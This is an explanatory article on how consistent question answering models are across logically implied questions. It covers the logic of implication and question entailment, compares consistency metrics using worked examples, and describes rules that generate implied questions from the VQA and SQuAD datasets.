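# Consistency of question answering models across logically implied questions

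## When one answer settles another question

Question answering is the task of answering questions in ordinary language using given material, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text. Researchers usually judge a question answering model, a program trained for this task, by the share of questions it answers correctly. A smaller line of research examines whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The answer to one question often settles the answer to another, and a model is inconsistent when it gives an answer and then denies something that follows from it.

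Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, give an example of inconsistent answers about a photograph of a bird. A model with a component built for counting correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?". It then contradicted that answer three times, answering "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?".

The photograph comes from VQA, the best-known dataset for visual question answering, which is the task of answering natural-language questions about images. Some of its questions require only recognizing an object, while others require common sense or spatial reasoning. The same failure occurs with text. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 questions, each answer is a span of words from a given paragraph. One paragraph reports that Kublai Khan made his eldest son, Zhenjin, Crown Prince, and that Zhenjin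 died before him, in 1285. A model correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" but then answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?".

Accuracy doesn't capture either failure, because it scores each answer separately. If the test set contains "How many birds?" but not the follow-ups, the model gets credit for its answer and the inconsistency goes undetected. Ribeiro and colleagues find numbers in 12.3% of the answers in VQA but in only 0.3% of the questions, so a model learns to produce numbers but rarely has to interpret one in a question. Even if the test included the follow-ups, accuracy would count three more errors without showing that they conflict with the correct answer. Guessing can also raise accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that "yes" is right for 87% of the VQA questions that begin "Do you see a", and "tennis" for 41% of those that begin "What sport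 is". In *GQA*, which introduced a large dataset of computer-generated questions about photographs, Hudson and Manning (2019) call accuracy "potentially misleading" and argue that consistency is harder to achieve by educated guesses, since it depends on the connections between questions.

### Implications and the direction of the arrow

Ribeiro and colleagues write an item of a dataset as a triple (c, q, a): a context c, which is the image or paragraph, a question q and its answer a. An implication is then a relation

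(c, q, a) → (c, q′, a′),

which means that if a is the right answer to q, then a′ is the right answer to q′ in the same context. Here q is the source question and q′ the implied question. Since the context stays the same, one can drop it and write (q, a) → (q′, a′).

One answer implies another only if the second follows from the first for every image or paragraph. Someone who is told that the answer to "How many zebras are there?" is 4 can answer "Are there any zebras?" with certainty, without seeing the picture. The answer to "Is this scene taken in the wild?" is probably yes, but that is only a good guess, because the zebras could be in a zoo.

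*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) defines implication between question-answer pairs by turning each pair into a proposition, since a question alone is neither true nor false. "Is it winter?" with the answer "yes" becomes "It is winter", which is true or false of a given image. "What is the color of the horse?" with the answer "white" becomes "The horse is white". One pair implies another when the first proposition implies the second. Many pairs have no such link. For example, knowing that it is night does not help determine whether there is a bench in the picture.

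For VQA, Ribeiro and colleagues generate three kinds of yes/no implications. If the answer to "What color is the couch?" is "blue", a logical equivalence restates that fact ("Is the couch blue?", yes), a necessary condition asks about something it requires ("Is there anything blue in the picture?", yes), and a mutual exclusion asks about something it rules out ("Is the couch orange?", no). SQuAD does not allow yes/no answers because every answer has to be a span of the paragraph, so implied questions there, such as "Who died in 1285?", ask for another piece of the same fact.

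The implication arrow points one way unless there is a reason for it to point both ways. Tascon-Morales and colleagues use the terms from logic: the proposition before the arrow is a sufficient condition for the one after it, and the proposition after the arrow is a necessary condition for the one before it. "The horse is white" is sufficient for "The horse is not brown", so if the horse is brown, it cannot be white. But "The horse is not brown" does not imply "The horse is white", because the horse may be black. When the arrow points both ways, the two propositions are equivalent. Their example is a vegetarian pizza and a pizza without meat. These are equivalent only if fish counts as meat, so such links can depend on everyday knowledge and on how words are used.

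In strict logic, all three kinds of implied fact are necessary conditions of the source answer, including the fact that a blue couch is not orange. Ribeiro and colleagues use "necessary condition" more narrowly, for a weaker fact that the source answer implies.

The direction of an implication determines which answers contradict each other. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to "Is the couch blue?" and "no" to "Is there anything blue in the picture?" Answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second is consistent, since something else, such as a cushion, may be blue. For "Is the couch blue?" and "Is the couch orange?", only two "yes" answers are contradictory, since both answers would be "no" for a grey couch. If two questions are equivalent, their answers contradict each other whenever they differ. A scoring method that treated every related pair as equivalent would therefore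 report contradictions where there are none.

### Paraphrase, implication and question entailment

A paraphrase asks the same question in other words. "What color is the balloon?" and "Which color does the balloon have?" should get the same answer, and one can check whether they do without knowing the correct answer. Such tests measure whether a model is robust to wording. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes its questions, which concern the same visual fact but may have different answers, from paraphrases. If the balloon is red, "Is the balloon red?" should get "yes" and "Is the balloon blue?" should get "no". These questions differ by one word but need opposite answers, so a model that gave similar replies to similar wording would do well on paraphrases and badly on these questions.

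Logical equivalence is the logical relation closest to paraphrase, and some tests use equivalent questions to check consistency. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) introduces ConVBench, a test for vision-language models (large language models that also take images as input). It pairs each image with two logically equivalent questions whose answers should agree.

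Unlike a paraphrase, an implication depends on the answer to the source question. Hudson and Manning give the example "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?". If the answer is "yes", then there is also a red fruit to the left of the plate, and the plate is to the right of the apple. If the answer is "no", there may still be a red fruit there, such as a strawberry. Hudson and Manning therefore define the set of implied questions for each question-answer pair.

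Other pairs of questions have a stronger link, which does not depend on the answer. Whatever color the apple is, anyone who knows its color can also say whether it is red and whether it is green. Philosophers and linguists call this entailment between questions. In *Partitioning Logical Space*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990) define a question Q as entailing a question R if, in every possible situation, whatever gives a complete true answer to Q also gives a complete true answer to R. Their standard example is "Who walks in the garden?", which entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?".

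The mathematics behind the definition is simple. Groenendijk and Stokhof treat a question as a partition, a division of all possible situations into cells that do not overlap, with one cell for each complete answer. Suppose that Mary and John are the only people there are. "Who walks in the garden?" then has four cells: nobody walks, only Mary walks, only John walks, or both do. "Does Mary walk in the garden?" has two, yes and no. Q entails R when every cell of Q lies inside a single cell of R:

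for every X in Q there is a Y in R such that X ⊆ Y.

The cells "only Mary" and "both" lie inside "yes", and "nobody" and "only John" lie inside "no", so the entailment holds. The reverse entailment fails because "yes, Mary walks" can be true whether or not John walks.

In this picture, an implication (q, a) → (q′, a′) in the consistency tests requires only the cell of q for the answer a to lie inside the cell of q′ for a′. Question entailment requires every cell of q to lie inside some cell of q′. "How many birds are there?" entails "Are there any birds?", because each possible number settles the second question. The question about the red apple does not entail the question about the red fruit, because a "yes" to the first settles the second but a "no" leaves both answers possible. Many papers on question answering models call their implied questions "entailed questions", but they usually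 mean the weaker relation, in which the answer to q is given.

Both relations can also depend on background facts. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, describe a party where everyone invited, and nobody else, is going. Among people who know this, "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" entail each other, although neither entails the other by logic alone. Common-sense implications depend on background facts in the same way. Ray and colleagues infer from a "yes" to "Is it a vegetarian pizza?" that the pizza has no pepperoni, which requires knowing that pepperoni is meat.

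### The assumption of a complete answer

In the garden example, "John" settles whether Mary walks only if the answer names everyone who does. Groenendijk and Stokhof hold that people read answers this way by default. If someone asks who walks in the garden and hears "John and Mary", they naturally conclude that nobody else does. A speaker who doesn't intend a complete list has to signal this, for instance by saying "at least John and Mary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* calls a complete answer of this kind the "true exhaustive answer". If only Paul and Nina are coming to dinner, for example, the exhaustive answer to "Who is coming?" is that only Paul and Nina are.

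Mutual exclusion needs the same assumption. Answering "red" to "What color is the rose?" implies that the rose is not white only if "red" gives its whole color. If the rose has red and white petals, an annotator may well write "red". A model that answers "red" and then "yes" to "Is the rose white?" has said nothing false, yet the rule would count a contradiction. The answer "red" still implies "yes" to "Is the rose red?" and to "Is there anything red in the picture?". However, it is no longer equivalent to "yes" to "Is the rose red?", because the rose being red does not imply that "red" is the full answer to the question about its color.

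Such cases do occur. Ribeiro and colleagues generated an implication from a building being made of brick to the answer "no" for "Is the building in the back, made of stone?", but plenty of brick buildings have stone in them. Their rule for numbers is safer. It takes the answer n to a counting question and asks whether there are n + 1 of the thing, so the answer "1" implies "no" to "Are there 2 birds?" That is right whether "2 birds" means exactly two or at least two. If the rule subtracted one instead, going from three birds to "Are there 2 birds?", the right answer would depend on which meaning was intended.

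The Zhenjin example needs more careful treatment than it was given. "Kublai" is the wrong answer according to the paragraph, but it contradicts the earlier answer only if we assume it is a complete list of those who died in 1285, since two people can die in the same year. Groenendijk and Stokhof also discuss questions for which one good answer out of several is enough, such as where in Amsterdam Italian newspapers are sold. Hudson and Manning avoid some of these difficulties in their dataset by not asking what is on the table, since several things may be, and by not using pink as a wrong alternative to orange, since the two colors are too similar.

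### Consistency and correctness

When an implication does hold, two answers that contradict it include at least one false answer. An evaluator can tell this without knowing the right answer to either question, which is useful when nobody has labeled the images. But the contradiction does not show which answer is false, and both may be. For example, if a picture contains three birds and a model answers "1" to "How many birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?", both answers are wrong.

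Answers that agree with each other can still all be wrong. Ray and colleagues showed a picture of a small child to a model they had trained to be more consistent. The model answered "large" to "What size is child?", "no" to "Is child small?" and "yes" to "Is child large?", which is consistent but wrong all three times. Tascon-Morales and colleagues found the same problem in models that grade a disease of the retina as 0, 1 or 2 from medical images. Two models gave the wrong grade and a wrong answer to a related question, but the two answers didn't contradict each other. In the extreme case, a model that ignored its input and always answered as if the picture showed the same red rose would be fully consistent and almost always wrong.

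A consistency rate means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. Ribeiro and colleagues, like Hudson and Manning, test implied questions only where the model got the source question right, so every inconsistency they find is also an error on the implied question. Tascon-Morales and colleagues count contradictions whether or not the source answer was correct, so a model can avoid a contradiction by getting both questions wrong.

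## How agreement between answers is scored

Researchers measure consistency in several ways, and the same answers can score 33% by one method and 67% by another. To see why, suppose a model answers nine questions about three photographs.

- Photograph A shows a dog. The model answers "dog" to "What animal is this?" and "yes" to the only implied question, "Is there a dog?". Both answers are right.
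- Photograph B shows two birds. The model correctly answers "2" to "How many birds are there?". It gets one implied question right ("yes" to "Are there 2 birds?") and two wrong ("no" to "Are there any birds?" and "yes" to "Are there 3 birds?").
- Photograph C shows a red mug. The model answers "blue" to "What color is the mug?", "no" to "Is the mug red?" and "yes" to "Is the mug blue?". All three answers are wrong, but they fit together.

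Plain accuracy is 4 out of 9, or 44.4%. In the formulas below, r(q) is 1 if the model answers question q correctly and 0 otherwise. E(q) is the set of questions that follow from the source question q and its right answer.

### Conditional accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues take the source questions that a model answered correctly and measure how often it also gets their implied questions right. Pooled over all implications, this is

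Σ r(q) · r(q′) / Σ r(q),

where both sums run over every pair of a source question q and an implied question q′ in E(q). Photographs A and B supply four pairs with a correct source answer, and the model gets two of the four implied questions right, so it scores 50%. Photograph C drops out. For SQuAD, Ribeiro and colleagues accept any answer that overlaps with the implied one. That is lenient, since a long span passes if it contains one right word.

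Hudson and Manning use almost the same idea for GQA but average in a different order. They compute the model's accuracy on E(q) for each correctly answered source question, and then take the mean over those source questions. If Q is the set of correctly answered source questions, the score is

(1 / |Q|) · Σ over q in Q of [ Σ over q′ in E(q) of r(q′) / |E(q)| ].

Photograph A now contributes 100% and photograph B 33.3%, which average to 66.7%. Pooling gives more weight to source questions for which the rules produce more implied questions, while averaging per source question weights them all equally. Either method is defensible, but a pooled figure from one paper is not comparable with a per-source figure from another.

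### Scores over sets and pairs

In ConVQA, Ray and colleagues group questions about one visual fact into a set and don't single out any of them as the source. Perfect consistency (Perf-Con) is the share of sets in which the model gets everything right, and average consistency (Avg-Con) is the mean accuracy within a set. For N sets s,

Perf-Con = (1 / N) · Σ over s of Π over q in s of r(q)

Avg-Con = (1 / N) · Σ over s of [ Σ over q in s of r(q) / |s| ].

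Only photograph A is perfect, so Perf-Con is 33.3%. The accuracies within the three sets are 100%, 50% and 0%, so Avg-Con is 50%.

Perf-Con depends heavily on the size of the sets. A model that gets each question right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, would answer every question correctly in 34% of sets of three but only 17% of sets of five. Avg-Con barely measures consistency. It is accuracy with each set weighted equally, so it equals plain accuracy when all sets have the same size. The untuned model that Ray and colleagues tested on their logic-based questions had an Avg-Con of 71.36% and a plain accuracy of 70.34%.

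Tascon-Morales and colleagues count violated implications. Let G be the set of all implications (qᵢ, aᵢ) → (qⱼ, aⱼ) between question-answer pairs about the same image in the test set, and let eᵢ be 1 if the model's answer to qᵢ is aᵢ and 0 otherwise. The number of violations I and the consistency c are

I = Σ over G of eᵢ · (1 − eⱼ)

c = 1 − I / |G|.

In the example there are six implications. The model violates two of them, both about the birds, so c is 66.7%.

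The 2026 benchmark ConVBench, from *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, has two scores for a pair of equivalent questions q₁ and q₂. "Consistency" is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right or both wrong, and "robust accuracy" is the share in which it gets both right:

consistency = mean of [ r(q₁) · r(q₂) + (1 − r(q₁)) · (1 − r(q₂)) ]

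robust accuracy = mean of [ r(q₁) · r(q₂) ].

If we treat each source question and implied question in the example as such a pair, we get six pairs. The model answers both questions correctly in two pairs and both incorrectly in the two about the mug. Consistency is therefore 66.7% (four of six pairs), and robust accuracy is 33.3% (two of six).

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional accuracy, pooled | 2 of 4 | 50% |
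| Conditional accuracy, per source question | (100% + 33.3%) / 2 | 66.7% |
| Perf-Con | 1 of 3 sets | 33.3% |
| Avg-Con | (100% + 50% + 0%) / 3 | 50% |
| Implications not violated | 1 − 2/6 | 66.7% |
| Both right or both wrong | 4 of 6 | 66.7% |
| Both right | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |

### Contradictions that start from a wrong answer

If the model still gives "blue" as the mug's color but changes its last two answers to "yes" for "Is the mug red?" and "no" for "Is the mug blue?", the number of contradictions rises from two to four. Both changed answers are now correct, but each contradicts "blue".

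Neither version of conditional accuracy changes, because both leave out the mug when the model gets its color wrong. Perf-Con and the share of pairs with both answers right stay the same too. Avg-Con rises from 50% to 72.2%, since the model now gets two more questions right. Only the share of pairs with both answers right or both wrong falls, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

The share of unviolated implications also stays at 66.7%. Tascon-Morales and colleagues define an inconsistency without regard to whether the answers are correct, but their formula takes the answers aᵢ and aⱼ from the test set, which contains the right answers. The formula therefore counts a violation only when the model gets the sufficient condition right and the necessary condition wrong. "The mug is blue" is not in the test set, so contradicting it does not count as a violation.

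As a result, the unviolated share and pooled conditional accuracy count the same violations and differ only in what they divide by. If s is the share of implications whose source question the model answered correctly, then

unviolated share = 1 − s · (1 − pooled conditional accuracy).

In the example this is 1 − (4/6) · (1/2), or 66.7%. A model that got every source question wrong would score 100%. The factor s can also give a worse model a higher score than a better one. A model that gets 50% of the source questions right and has a conditional accuracy of 60% leaves 80% of implications unviolated, while a model with 90% and 70% leaves 73% unviolated.

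Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, describe the same pair of measures for rules in general. Their global violation rate is the share of all examples that break a rule, and their conditional rate is the share among examples where the "if" part of the rule holds. They recommend reading the two together because a model can lower the global rate by making fewer predictions that satisfy the "if" part. They tested the measures on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One rule for this task is that if sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. The language model BERT, trained on a standard dataset for the task, broke that rule on 18.6% of 100,000 sentence pairs, and on 60.3% of the pairs where it had predicted a contradiction in at least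 one order.

Li and colleagues also avoid the problem with the blue mug. They apply their rules to the model's predictions rather than to an annotator's labels, so every contradiction counts and the sentences don't need to be labeled. The same method would work for questions about images. If the model answers "blue", a rule can derive that it should also answer "yes" to "Is the mug blue?", without anyone knowing the mug's real color.

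### When both answers are wrong

Counting "both wrong" as agreement is reasonable for two equivalent questions with two possible answers each. If the right answers are "yes" and "no" and the model answers "no" and "yes", its answers describe a different but coherent situation. With open answers, two wrong answers can contradict each other and still count as consistent. Suppose three birds sit on a wire, and a model answers "5" to "How many birds are on the wire?" and "1" to "How many would be left if one flew away?". The pair counts as consistent because both answers are wrong, even though one bird leaving a group of five would leave four.

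The score also goes wrong on one-way implications. If a model counts three birds where there are two and answers "yes" to "Are there any birds?", the pair is scored as a disagreement, although the answers are compatible. ConVBench is meant to exclude such cases by using only equivalent questions, but its introductory example is doubtful. It pairs "Has the batter hit the ball?" with a question about whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter, yet a ball that the batter missed also ends up flying away.

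Weak models can get high agreement if two wrong answers count as agreeing. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, a small vision-language model, answered both questions wrong on 57.70% of ConVBench pairs and both right on only 4.38%, which gives it 62.08% agreement.

Removing contradictions does not necessarily remove errors. Tascon-Morales and colleagues tried a crude repair on LXMERT, an image-and-text model, by flipping the second answer whenever two yes/no answers violated an implication. The share of implications not violated rose from 76.24% to 87.56%, but accuracy fell from 75.10% to 65.82%. When the second answer had been correct, flipping it made the pair consistent but left both answers wrong.

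### What independent errors would give

A conditional accuracy of 70% sounds like evidence that a model's answers are connected, but it need not be. If getting the source question right has no bearing on getting the implied question right, then

P(implied right | source right) = P(implied right).

Conditional accuracy is the model's accuracy on the implied questions whose source question it answered correctly. A model that answers 70% of the implied questions correctly, with no link to its earlier answers, would also score 70% on this measure. Conditional accuracy should therefore be compared with plain accuracy on all the implied questions, including those whose source question the model got wrong. Accuracy on the source questions is not a suitable baseline, because many source questions in VQA are open, while the implied ones are yes/no questions that random guessing gets right half the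 time.

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, paired questions that need some reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", with sub-questions about what is visible, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?". Pythia, a leading VQA model of 2018, got both right in 50.05% of pairs, only the main question in 19.73%, only the sub-question in 17.40% and neither in 12.83%. When it got the main question right, it also got the sub-question right 71.73% of the time (50.05 / (50.05 + 19.73)), which is its conditional accuracy. Its plain accuracy on the sub-questions was 67.45% (50.05 + 17.40). If its answers to the two questions were independent, its conditional accuracy would also be 67.45%, so the connection between them adds only about 4.3 percentage points.

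Logical consistency accounts for only part of those 4.3 points. Some photographs are dark or cluttered, and a model will tend to get several questions about them wrong for that reason alone.

Further training on sub-questions made Pythia better at answering them, but its answers were no more closely connected than before. Its conditional accuracy rose from 71.73% to 76.20%, which alone would suggest greater consistency. But its plain accuracy on sub-questions rose more, from 67.45% to 72.61%, so the difference between the two shrank from 4.3 points to 3.6. Selvaraju and colleagues also computed conditional accuracy on a balanced version of the sub-questions, to check that models were not exploiting common answers. On that version, it fell slightly, from 75.67% to 74.58%.

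Agreement rates need the same correction. If a model gets a share p₁ of the first questions right and p₂ of the second, independent errors would still make it right on both or wrong on both at the rate

c_exp = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂).

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses this formula to compare models with people, and calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors were independent. At 71.9% accuracy, they would still agree on 60%. For DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, the two ConVBench rates imply that independent errors would produce agreement of roughly 57% to 64%, depending on how its right answers are divided between the two questions. The observed agreement of 62% is within that range, so it is not evidence of consistency.

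The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied to patterns of errors in people and image classifiers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the model gets exactly the same items right in both columns. The formula works equally well if the columns are one model's results on source and implied questions. For Pythia, c_obs is 62.9% and c_exp is 56.9%, so κ is only about 0.14, and further training on sub-questions lowers it to about 0.12.

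Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it, as *Beyond accuracy* points out. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ is undefined if both accuracies are perfect, is 0 if only one is, and can cover its full range from −1 to 1 only if the two are equal. This matters because implied questions are often easier than their source questions. A model that gets 50% of source questions and 90% of implied questions right cannot have a κ above 0.2, however much its errors overlap. Kappa also uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two contradictory wrong answers as agreement.

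### Constant answers

A model can also score well by giving the same answer to everything. Hudson and Manning tested a network that saw the image but not the question. It answered only 17.82% of GQA questions correctly, yet its conditional accuracy was 62.40%. This is probably because it got almost no open questions right (1.74%), so nearly all the source questions that counted had two possible answers. If the network says "yes" to every question about an image, it gets "Is there a red apple to the left of the plate?" right whenever the answer is "yes", and then it also gets "Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate?" right. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each broad type of question had a conditional accuracy of 51.78%.

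The VQA implications have the same weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues could generate a logical equivalence for 56.8% of questions, a necessary condition for 50.2% and a mutual exclusion for 34.6%. In their examples, the right answer is "yes" for the first two kinds and "no" for mutual exclusion. If that pattern holds throughout and each covered question yields one implication of each kind, a model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question would score about 76%, slightly more than any of the three VQA models they tested. It would get every mutual exclusion wrong, so separate scores for the three kinds are more informative than their average.

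On pairs of equivalent questions, a model that always answers "yes" gets perfect agreement whenever the two right answers are the same, because it is either right on both or wrong on both. Perf-Con is less vulnerable to this, because a constant answer gets at least one question wrong in any set that has both "yes" and "no" as right answers. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle. It asks at least four variants of every question and varies the right answers, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 2.9%. Asking a yes/no question together with its negation also exposes constant answers, without needing an answer key. A consistent model never gives both questions the same answer, a model that guesses at random does so half the time, and a model that always gives the same answer does so every time.

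### Scoring without correct answers

All the scores in the table require someone to know the right answers. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric (VL-LCM), which does not. It compares the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its answers when the same thing is asked in two ways. The first is a multiple-choice question with all K choices, where P_MC(aₖ) is the probability the model gives to choice k. The second is a separate yes-or-no question for each choice, shown alone, about whether it is right, where P_YN(aₖ) is the probability the model gives to "yes".

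If choice k is the answer, the model should accept it and reject all the others. Gu and colleagues call these the sufficient and the necessary condition:

P_suf(aₖ) = P_YN(aₖ)

P_nec(aₖ) = the smallest value of 1 − P_YN(aᵢ) among the other choices i.

The minimum means that one rival choice the model also accepts is enough to bring the score down. The geometric mean of the two gives a joint yes/no score for choice k:

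P_JYN(aₖ) = √( P_suf(aₖ) · P_nec(aₖ) ).

The metric combines this with the multiple-choice probability and takes the best choice:

P_LC = the largest value of √( P_MC(aₖ) · P_JYN(aₖ) ) over all k.

In the earlier example of the red mug, the choices are red, blue, green and white. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.1 in the multiple-choice version. When each color is a separate yes/no question, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for blue, 0.6 for red, and 0.1 each for green and white. For blue, P_suf is 0.9 and P_nec is 0.4, because red is the strongest rival. P_JYN is then 0.6, and the score is √(0.8 · 0.6), or 0.69. No other color scores higher, so P_LC is 0.69. If the probability of "yes" for red fell to 0.1, P_LC would rise to 0.85. The model would be more consistent but still wrong about the mug, a limitation that Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

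When the right answer is known, they compute the same quantity for the right choice alone. This value can never exceed P_LC, and for the mug it is only 0.16.

A model that always answers "yes" gets a VL-LCM of 0 because it fails to reject the other choices, and one that always answers "no" gets 0 because it accepts none. But a model that only guesses, giving each of four choices a probability of 0.25 and answering "yes" to each with probability 0.5, scores 0.35. Low values are therefore hard to interpret.

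As evidence that VL-LCM works, Gu and colleagues report its correlation across 11 models with scores that do use right answers. On MMMU, a benchmark of difficult questions with images, the correlation was 0.54 with plain multiple-choice accuracy and 0.92 with a score that combines multiple-choice accuracy and accuracy on the joint yes/no test. The second correlation is higher partly because VL-LCM uses the same yes/no answers. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and, for a question with four choices, five queries instead of the usual one. Gu and colleagues leave open how to extend it to questions without a fixed list of choices, such as "What color is the mug?"

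## Rules that derive implied questions from VQA and SQuAD

Measuring consistency requires questions whose answers follow from other answers, and neither VQA nor SQuAD came with a list of them. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote rules that generate these questions. The rules use grammar and a database of word meanings to turn a question and its correct answer into a new question and answer. They are easy enough to apply to a whole dataset, but they make mistakes when grammar and word meanings don't reliably show what the original answer implies.

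An implication is usable only if the new question is well formed, its answer is right, and the source answer implies that answer. One of the last two conditions can hold without the other, as in the earlier question about whether the zebras are in the wild.

### From a VQA answer to a yes/no question

For VQA, the program first runs the question through a dependency parser, which works out the grammatical relations between words. The parser identifies the main verb, the subject and the object, as well as auxiliaries such as "did" and forms of "to be", which may have to move.

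To make a logical equivalence, the program combines the question and answer into a statement, then turns the statement into a yes/no question. "Who painted the wall?" with the answer "man" becomes "The man painted the wall". That sentence has no auxiliary, so the program adds one and gets "Did the man paint the wall?", with the answer "yes". If the statement already has an auxiliary, the program moves it to the front. "What are the men sitting on?" with the answer "bench" becomes "Are the men sitting on the bench?".

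Answers in VQA are often a bare noun, and inserting one directly would give "Did man paint the wall?". The program adds words such as "the" and "a" where they belong, using a 4-gram language model that scores how natural a sentence is by how often its sequences of up to four words occur in a large collection of text. For example, the program turned "Where is the fork?" and the annotator's answer, "left of plate", into "Is the fork on the left of the plate?".

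The program uses a few heuristics to generate questions about necessary conditions. If the source question begins with "How many" and the answer is a number, the implied question is whether there are any of the things being counted. If the answer is a noun, the implied question is whether that thing is in the picture. For example, the answer "bathroom" to "What room is this?" produces "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" If the answer is a color, the implied question is whether there is anything of that color.

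A mutual exclusion needs a plausible wrong answer. The program looks for one in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links specific terms to more general ones. If WordNet lists an antonym of the correct answer, the program uses that. Otherwise it moves up to a more general term and back down to a different specific one, for example from "bathroom" to "room" to "kitchen". This can produce the question "Is this a kitchen?", with the answer "no". If the correct answer is a number n, the program uses n + 1 as the wrong answer.

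The step up and down WordNet assumes that two things of the same general kind exclude each other. This is usually true of a kitchen and a bathroom, but brick and stone are both building materials and can be used in the same building, which is why the question about the brick building is doubtful. The choice of general term also matters. The program turned "What is on the top of the clock tower?", answered "cross", into "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?", with the answer "no". It probably followed the wrong sense of "cross" or chose a term so general that almost anything falls under it.

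The program produced at least one implication for 67.3% of the VQA questions. The three kinds of implication covered 56.8%, 50.2% and 34.6% of the questions. If each covered question has one implication of that kind, there are about 142 implications per 100 source questions, or 2.1 for each question that has any.

The rules do worst when the source question is a yes/no question. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, applied them to all of VQA v2 and obtained 531,091 implied questions for the training part and 255,682 for the validation part, or about 1.2 per source question. They found that the rules often could not produce all three kinds, especially from yes/no questions, and that about 40% of source questions yielded no implied questions. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, got only "Is this a home?" and the strange "Is this an unchristian home?" from "Is this a Christian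 home?".

### From a SQuAD answer to a question about another phrase

SQuAD answers have to be spans of the paragraph, so yes/no questions don't work there and the program needs different rules.

The program again starts by combining the question and answer into a statement, but it uses an existing system for this step, QA2D (short for "question and answer to declarative"). *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) introduced QA2D to create training data for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

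Turning a question and its answer into a statement involves choices that speakers make without noticing. For example, "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's" should become "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries". The system has to work out that "where" belongs with "go" and not with "buy", remove "does" and change "go" to "goes", and supply a preposition that appears in neither the question nor the answer. It also has to decide whether the answer needs an article, since one says "Sam works at WHO" but "Sam works at the UN".

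Demszky and colleagues built two versions. The first applies hand-written rules to a dependency parse, and parsing errors cause about 10% of its mistakes. The second is a neural network, trained mostly on SquAD questions for which crowd workers had written or corrected the statement. On SQuAD, the rules produced exactly the same sentence as one of three human writers in 45% of cases, and the network in 53%. These figures understate the quality of both, because the same fact often has several good phrasings. When crowd workers rated grammar from 1 to 5 across five datasets, the rules averaged 3.8, the network 3.9 and human writers 4.6.

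The two versions make different mistakes. The rules produced a sentence saying Madonna "was born in August 16, 1958", which is ungrammatical but still true. The network got that preposition right, but it changed "Johnson crashed into the wall" to "Johnson shot into the wall". The second type of error is worse for generating implied questions because it changes the fact.

Ribeiro and colleagues don't say whether they used the rule-based or the neural version, but it was probably the rule-based one. The code that Demszky, Guu and Liang released as *QA2D* includes the rule-based version and lists the neural one as "coming soon". The word order of the implied questions also suggests the rules. For a question about a basketball sponsor, the rules produced "An example of … is Marathon Oil", while the network put "Marathon Oil" first. Ribeiro and colleagues' program turned a question about controlled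 substances into "An example of which kind of substance is Vicodin?", which has the same word order as the rules' output.

*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports that larger, newer QA2D networks still handled long or complicated questions poorly and often left the answer out of the statement. Forcing them to include it tended to produce nonsense, so the final system added the answer to the end of the sentence when more than half of the answer's words were missing.

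The program then parses the statement and looks for four kinds of phrase to ask about. It chooses the question word using simple rules and a named-entity tagger, which labels words as people, places, dates and so on. For example, it uses "when" for a phrase made up of "in" and a date, and "where" for "in" and a place.

| Phrase asked about | Share of SQuAD questions | Statement (source answer in italics) | Implied question and answer |
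|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 29.3% | Zhenjin died in *1285* | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin |
| Direct object | 10.0% | Denmark joined the EU in *1972* | What did Denmark join in 1972? the EU |
| Adjective | 29.7% | The Chinese famine began in *1331* | Which famine began in 1331? Chinese |
| Prepositional phrase | 46.1% | *Edison* received a bid in 1915 | When did Edison receive a bid? 1915 |

In the Zhenjin example, QA2D combines "When did Zhenjin die?" and "1285" into "Zhenjin died in 1285". The parser identifies "Zhenjin" as the subject of "died". Since Zhenjin is a person, "who" replaces the subject, which gives the question "Who died in 1285?" with the answer "Zhenjin". Asking about the prepositional phrase "in 1285" would only reproduce the source question.

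The rules produced at least one of the four kinds of implied question for 73.2% of SQuAD questions. A long statement can yield several questions of the same kind. For example, a statement about the Earth's lithosphere yielded four questions, two about adjectives and two about prepositional phrases.

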